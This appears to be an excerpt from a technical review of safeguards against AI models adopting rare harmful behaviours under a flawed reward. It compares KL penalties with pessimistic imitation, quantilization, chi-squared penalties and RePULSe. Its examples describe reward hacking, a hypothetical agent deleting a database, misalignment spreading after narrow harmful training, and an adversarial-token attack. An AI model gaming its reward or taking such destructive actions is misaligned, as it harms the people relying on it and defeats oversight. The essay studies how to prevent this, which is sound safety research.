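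The more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before training, the more similar their shifts tended to be. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the shifts could be rebuilt, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. In the final layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

The shared activation shifts may explain the penalty's effect on prompts outside training. Under the Fisher approximation, a penalty on the training prompts restrains answers to other prompts only to the extent that the same weight changes affect both. The shifts suggest that narrow harmful training mostly makes weight changes of this kind.

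The explanation remains untested, because Zhang and colleagues studied only three combinations of model and data, all without a KL penalty. Finding a shared shift in activations also doesn't prove that the shift causes the harmful answers. Kaczér and colleagues penalized changes in activations on the training data, and this had almost no effect on general misalignment. It also had almost no effect on the training topic, so the penalty was probably too weak to test the idea.

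### Why the results differ

A model can lose a skill with a smaller KL than it needs to acquire a rare harmful behavior. Qwen 2.5 7B's mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5%. If these figures were probabilities of a correct answer, the drop would require a KL of only 0.14 nats on mathematics prompts, by the two-class formula. Raising misaligned answers from 0.08% to 19.75%, as the medical data did, requires at least 0.91 nats on general prompts. Even a penalty that carried over perfectly to other prompts would therefore be better at preventing new harmful behavior than at preserving accuracy.

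The similarity between training and test prompts may matter too. Kaczér and colleagues trained on questions and answers in a chat format and tested on other questions in the same format. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the same coefficient, 0.1, but trained on documents and tested mathematics, coding and instruction following. If protection depends on shared internal directions, it should carry over less well from news articles to mathematics problems. But the two studies also differed in learning rate and in how many of the weights they trained, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

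KL coefficients from different training methods are not comparable. In InstructGPT, the penalty had a coefficient of 2.0 and was weighed against a reward model's score. Chen and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 and weighed the penalty against a pass-or-fail reward that GRPO had rescaled. In supervised training, the penalty is weighed against a loss that grows without limit as the model's probability for the training answer approaches zero. The same coefficient can also block one task and have almost no effect on another, as it did with the redefined arithmetic and the Faroese questions.

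How much unwanted change a penalty has to prevent also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused little forgetting with or without a penalty, while supervised training on outside text often caused a lot. The strongest evidence that a narrow KL penalty protects general behavior comes from supervised training on harmful answers. None of these studies tested whether the penalty keeps harm from spreading to other prompts when reinforcement learning rewards harmful answers.

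## Alternatives to a KL penalty toward an imitating reference

A developer who wants a stronger safeguard than the usual KL penalty can change the reference, change how training measures distance from it, or train against rare bad outputs directly. Several of these methods make rare behaviors much harder to adopt, but only methods that also constrain the model after training offer a guarantee on unseen prompts.

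### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators gives it, rather than averaging the hypotheses' predictions. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrators for help.

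Suppose the kettle company's imitator has two hypotheses about how the staff will reply to customers from 2030 on. Hypothesis A has 90% of the weight, and hypothesis B, under which half the replies are empty, has 10%.

| | Brief answer | Detailed answer | Empty reply | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 40% | 10% | 50% | – |
| Bayesian imitator | 67% | 28% | 5% | – |
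| Pessimistic imitator | 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

A policy that always sends empty replies has a KL divergence of 3 nats from the Bayesian imitator but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator takes the minimum over hypotheses, so an odd hypothesis can only lower an action's probability, whereas averaging lets it raise the probability of an odd action. The twins in Theorem 1, which predict that the demonstrators will start pursuing reward after a new event, would therefore cause requests for help instead of making the KL penalty for reward-seeking small.

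The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight to decide which are plausible enough. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Hypothesis B qualifies if α is 0.1 or less. With a larger α, the imitator would copy A and never ask for help, which would be a mistake if B were true.

Theorem 3 gives a safe value for α. Let μ be the true description of the demonstrators and w(μ) its starting weight. If α is below δw(μ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, μ remains among the plausible hypotheses at every step. In that case, Theorem 4 states that for any budget b,

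$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\le b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\le b$$

where ν_α is the pessimistic imitator. The proof takes one line. The minimum over a set that contains μ is never above μ's own probability, so the log-ratio to ν_α is at least as large as the log-ratio to μ for every action. In the example, a policy that always answers briefly is 0.92 nats from the pessimistic imitator, 0.36 from A and 0.92 from B, so the guarantee holds whichever hypothesis is true.

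If the demonstrators would never do something, no policy at a finite KL from the pessimistic imitator ν_α will do it either. But a policy within 10 nats of the demonstrators can still always take an action that they take only once in 22,000 times. Because this KL is the worst case over observations, the guarantee also covers unseen prompts, as long as the constraint is still enforced on them. In theory, then, the pessimistic imitator addresses both rare behaviors and unseen prompts, except for rare behaviors that the demonstrators themselves sometimes show.

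### What the guarantee would require

The first drawback is the number of requests for help. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, 95% confidence requires an α below about one in 10^302. The hypothesis that the staff will stop answering in 2030 then counts as plausible even with a billionth of the weight, so the imitator has to ask for help when 2030 arrives. The similar hypothesis about 2031 leads to another request a year later.

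Cohen and colleagues cite an encouraging result about these requests. If we cube the probability of asking for help at each step and add up the cubes over all future steps, the sum is finite. The probability can therefore exceed any fixed level, such as 1%, only a finite number of times. However, the total number of requests can keep growing. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the agent would ask for help about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

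Someone has to be available to answer when the policy refuses to act. If the policy could not refuse, it would use up KL just by acting. In the example, every policy that always replies is at least 0.69 nats from the pessimistic imitator at each reply. If the lowest probabilities added up to 0.99 at every token, writing 1,000 tokens would require about 10 nats. In the extreme case, the imitator gives every action zero probability, and no policy that always acts is within any finite KL budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy refuse to act, and suggest giving interrupted episodes zero utility so that it acts whenever the constraint allows.

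Theorem 3 also assumes that the data came from the demonstrators. A working system would have to avoid treating the policy's own actions as evidence about the demonstrators, because that mistake is how the twins gained weight in Theorem 1.

The largest obstacle is computation. Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable way to approximate the pessimistic imitator, so they could not test it. They mention ensembles as a possible step. A developer could train five imitators and use the lowest probability any of them gives. If four give an odd reply a probability of one in 1,000 and the fifth gives it one in a million, a policy that always sends that reply is 13.8 nats from the minimum, compared with 7.1 from the average. But if all five make the same mistake, taking the minimum is no better than using a single model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is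 possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

Even a perfect version would limit what the agent can achieve, because some superhuman strategies look nothing like human behavior. The researchers expect the approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but not the best possible.

### Why total variation is a weaker constraint

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy move 1% of its probability to any responses, so it can make a threat in 1% of its responses even if the reference never makes one.

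Theorem 2 shows that, under a limit on total variation distance from the reference, the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected utility. If it raised the probability of any other action, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would increase utility without increasing the distance. The result holds even if the reference copies the demonstrators perfectly. When the utility function is flawed, all the added probability goes to the actions most likely to exploit it.

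Limiting total variation instead of KL addresses neither rare behaviors nor unseen prompts. KL looks better in comparison because it leaves much more room for ordinary improvement at the same level of protection against a rare behavior, although it doesn't penalize rare behaviors heavily. A total variation limit of 0.01 and a KL limit of 0.08 nats both let a one-in-a-million behavior reach about 1%. But the KL limit lets the policy raise a common behavior from 50% to 70%, whereas the total variation limit stops it at 51%.

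### Sampling from the top of the reference

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilization in 2015. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions of a reference distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction. If this fraction is f, no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the reference. For any harm C(a) that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore

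$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\,C(a)=\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{f}\,C(a)=\frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}C(a)$$

where Q is the quantilizer. Picking from the top 1% can do at most 100 times as much expected harm as the reference, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

A quantilizer with f = 0.01 is 4.6 nats from the reference. A KL budget of 4.6 nats would let a one-in-a-million behavior reach 38%, but the quantilizer limits it to at most 0.01%. The quantilizer also restrains the policy in Theorem 1. If the twins together have a billionth of the weight, the probability of their predicted behavior is at most about one in 10 million.

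Taylor proved that no other method gives a better guarantee of this kind. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as the reference does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, in which case the policy would do t times as much harm as the reference. The developer therefore has to cap t. For a given cap, the policy earns the most reward by raising the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions to the cap and dropping the rest, which is quantilization.

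The guarantee is weak when a rare action is catastrophic. Suppose the reference agent deletes the kettle company's customer database in one task in a million, costing $100 million each time, and the deletion scores well. The expected loss is $100 per task under the reference and up to $10,000 with f = 0.01. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one deletion can rise from 1% to 63%.

The fraction also has to apply to whole episodes, because an agent that picks from the top 1% at each of ten steps can make a sequence of actions 10^20 times as likely as the reference does. MIRI lists repeated games among the method's weaknesses. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a form of independence between the costs.

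Hidden benefits can also break the guarantee. Suppose half of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of $1 million and half have a hidden cost of $1 million. These effects average to zero, but a quantilizer might pick only from the half with hidden costs. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilization gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If both benefits and costs are unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

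Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulations with misleading rewards. In one, the agent had to drive a car to a finish line but received reward for being far to the right, and an ordinary reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the reinforcement learners in all three simulations. They clearly beat plain imitation in a task with a hopping robot but did somewhat worse than it in the other two. In the pinball game, the top 1% was only about four of the 380 demonstrations, so limited data may have contributed to the weaker result.

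A quantilizer limits harm by limiting how strongly it optimizes. Critics object that it is just a weak optimizer, which is a fair description. Picking the best of 100 options requires 6.6 bits of information, so the method can do little that a few yes-or-no choices could not.

With a pass-or-fail reward, a heavy KL penalty has nearly the same effect as a quantilizer. At β = 0.22, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by about 100. The probability of a one-in-1,000 way of passing rises to about 9%, compared with 10% under the quantilizer. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is 485 million. The quantilizer's advantage is that its cap doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

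Quantilization limits how much more likely rare reference behaviors can become, and the limit can also hold on unseen prompts if developers apply the method whenever the model answers. One way is to draw 100 responses from the reference and return the highest-scoring one, so that no response is more than 100 times as likely as under the reference. This requires 100 times as much generation, and it does not help if the reference itself behaves badly on the new prompt. Training a network to produce such responses directly would avoid the extra generation, but the limit would no longer be guaranteed on prompts outside training.

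### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself, where KL uses the logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

Always showing a behavior that the reference shows once in 1,000 responses requires a χ² divergence of 999. If the reference shows it once in a million responses, the required χ² rises to 999,999, while the required KL only doubles. If χ² is at most K, a behavior with probability p under the reference can have probability at most p + √(Kp(1 − p)) under the new policy. Dividing p by about four halves this ceiling, whereas halving the ceiling under a KL budget requires squaring p.

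Each limit in the next table is just loose enough to let a policy sample only from the best 1% of the reference's responses. The entries show how common a rare behavior could become under each limit.

| Probability under the reference | Total variation of 0.99 | KL of 4.6 nats | χ² of 99 | Ratio cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 75% | 32% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 38% | 1% | 0.01% |
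| 1 in a trillion | 99% | 18% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |

χ² also removes the easiest route to catastrophic Goodhart. In the earlier example of a reward with a 1/t² tail, the KL fell toward zero as the policy turned to rarer responses, but the χ² stays at about 100. For any reward with a finite variance, a small χ² allows only a small gain.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to show when optimizing a flawed reward is safe. Rescale the proxy reward and the true reward so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, and call them z̃ and z. If their correlation is ρ, with ρ above zero, then

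$$\tilde z=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$$

where the error e also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ². Solving for z gives their Theorem 5.1:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi z\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\tilde z-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations at a χ² of 4 must improve the true reward by at least 1 standard deviation. If the same gain required a χ² of 25, the bound would be negative and would not guarantee any improvement. The theorem does not show that training can reach a positive bound, but a developer who knows the correlation can check whether a trained policy has reached one.

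A chi-squared penalty addresses rare behaviors but not unseen prompts. When developers estimate it from samples on training prompts, it misses the same things a KL penalty does.

### Penalizing unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states an agent visits as well as the actions it takes, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward favored spending less on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference took similar actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

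They compared penalties in settings where they could measure the true reward. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy reward was average speed and the true reward was shorter total commute time. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

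| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

For glucose, nearly all the improvement came from including states, and the choice between χ² and KL mattered little. In the chatbot experiment, χ² scored 0.13 higher than KL, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this is weak evidence that χ² is better for language models. Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which developers normally don't have, but the χ² penalties on states worked well over a wider range of coefficients.

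The chatbot column has no separate results for states because the two penalties are the same when a model writes a single response, which does not affect the next prompt. The penalties differ for an agent that browses websites or holds a long conversation.

The probability that a policy reaches a given state is hard to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's, and they estimate the probability ratio from its confidence. This estimate can reveal during training that the policy is entering unfamiliar situations, which a penalty averaged over the reference's recorded episodes might miss. But a sample of 10,000 reference states isn't enough to tell whether a state missing from it has a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion. The method also has no data on situations that never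 arise in the training environment.

### Training against rare bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy samples it. As bad responses become rarer, training has fewer chances to suppress them further. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RePULSe, a method that trains a second language model to find bad responses.

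The second model learns to sample from a distribution that favors low rewards:

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa\,r(x,y)}$$

This is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed. If a one-in-a-million response scores 4 points below all the others and κ is 5, σ gives it a probability of 99.8%. The same exponential that lets a rare exploit dominate a policy makes a rare failure easy to sample here. σ also depends on the current policy's probabilities, so the search focuses on the bad responses that the policy is most likely to give.

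Each training step combines two updates. One raises the average reward in the usual way. The other lowers the policy's probability of producing samples drawn from the second model, which are reweighted to match σ more closely. A coefficient sets the strength of this second update. Each step takes about twice as much sampling as ordinary training, so Zhao and colleagues gave RePULSe half as many policy updates in their main comparisons.

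In a toy experiment, a small model completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. These completions were short enough to calculate the exact probability that one would contain a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

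They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using a KL penalty and 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. On held-out prompts from the same sources, RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between the average penalized reward and the frequency of bad responses. Each evaluation of the larger model used 10,000 responses, too few to show whether a failure has become as rare as one in a million.

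Some tradeoff is unavoidable under a KL penalty. The optimal policy gives bad outputs some probability if the reference does, so any other policy, including one with fewer bad outputs, must score lower on the penalized objective. But the necessary loss is tiny. If bad outputs have a probability p under the optimal policy, removing them and rescaling the rest lowers the objective by

$$\beta\log\frac{1}{1-p}\approx\beta p$$

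With β = 0.2 and one bad output in 1,000, this loss is 0.0002 points. A larger loss would come from imperfect training, such as training that also lowers the probability of good responses. Zhao and colleagues found that updating too strongly against bad outputs noticeably reduced the average return.

RePULSe's search finds only outputs that the reward model scores badly. If the reward model overrates flattery or a way of cheating, the search will miss it, and the ordinary reward update will still encourage it. A better-behaved starting model could also make the search harder, because its bad outputs may be too rare for the second model to learn from. The second model is also a hazard, since its training makes it produce harmful text, and a large version could do damage if someone stole or released it.

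RePULSe addresses rare bad behaviors that the reward model scores low. A developer could also apply it to the reference before reward training. Reducing a behavior's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion would double the KL divergence needed for the policy to adopt it fully.

Any protection on unseen prompts depends on how well the training generalizes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an automated attack that added ten tokens, chosen to provoke a harmful answer, to each of ten held-out harmful prompts. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 responses was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate. Developers would have to add other kinds of prompt to the training data to cover them, as InstructGPT's developers did with pretraining text.
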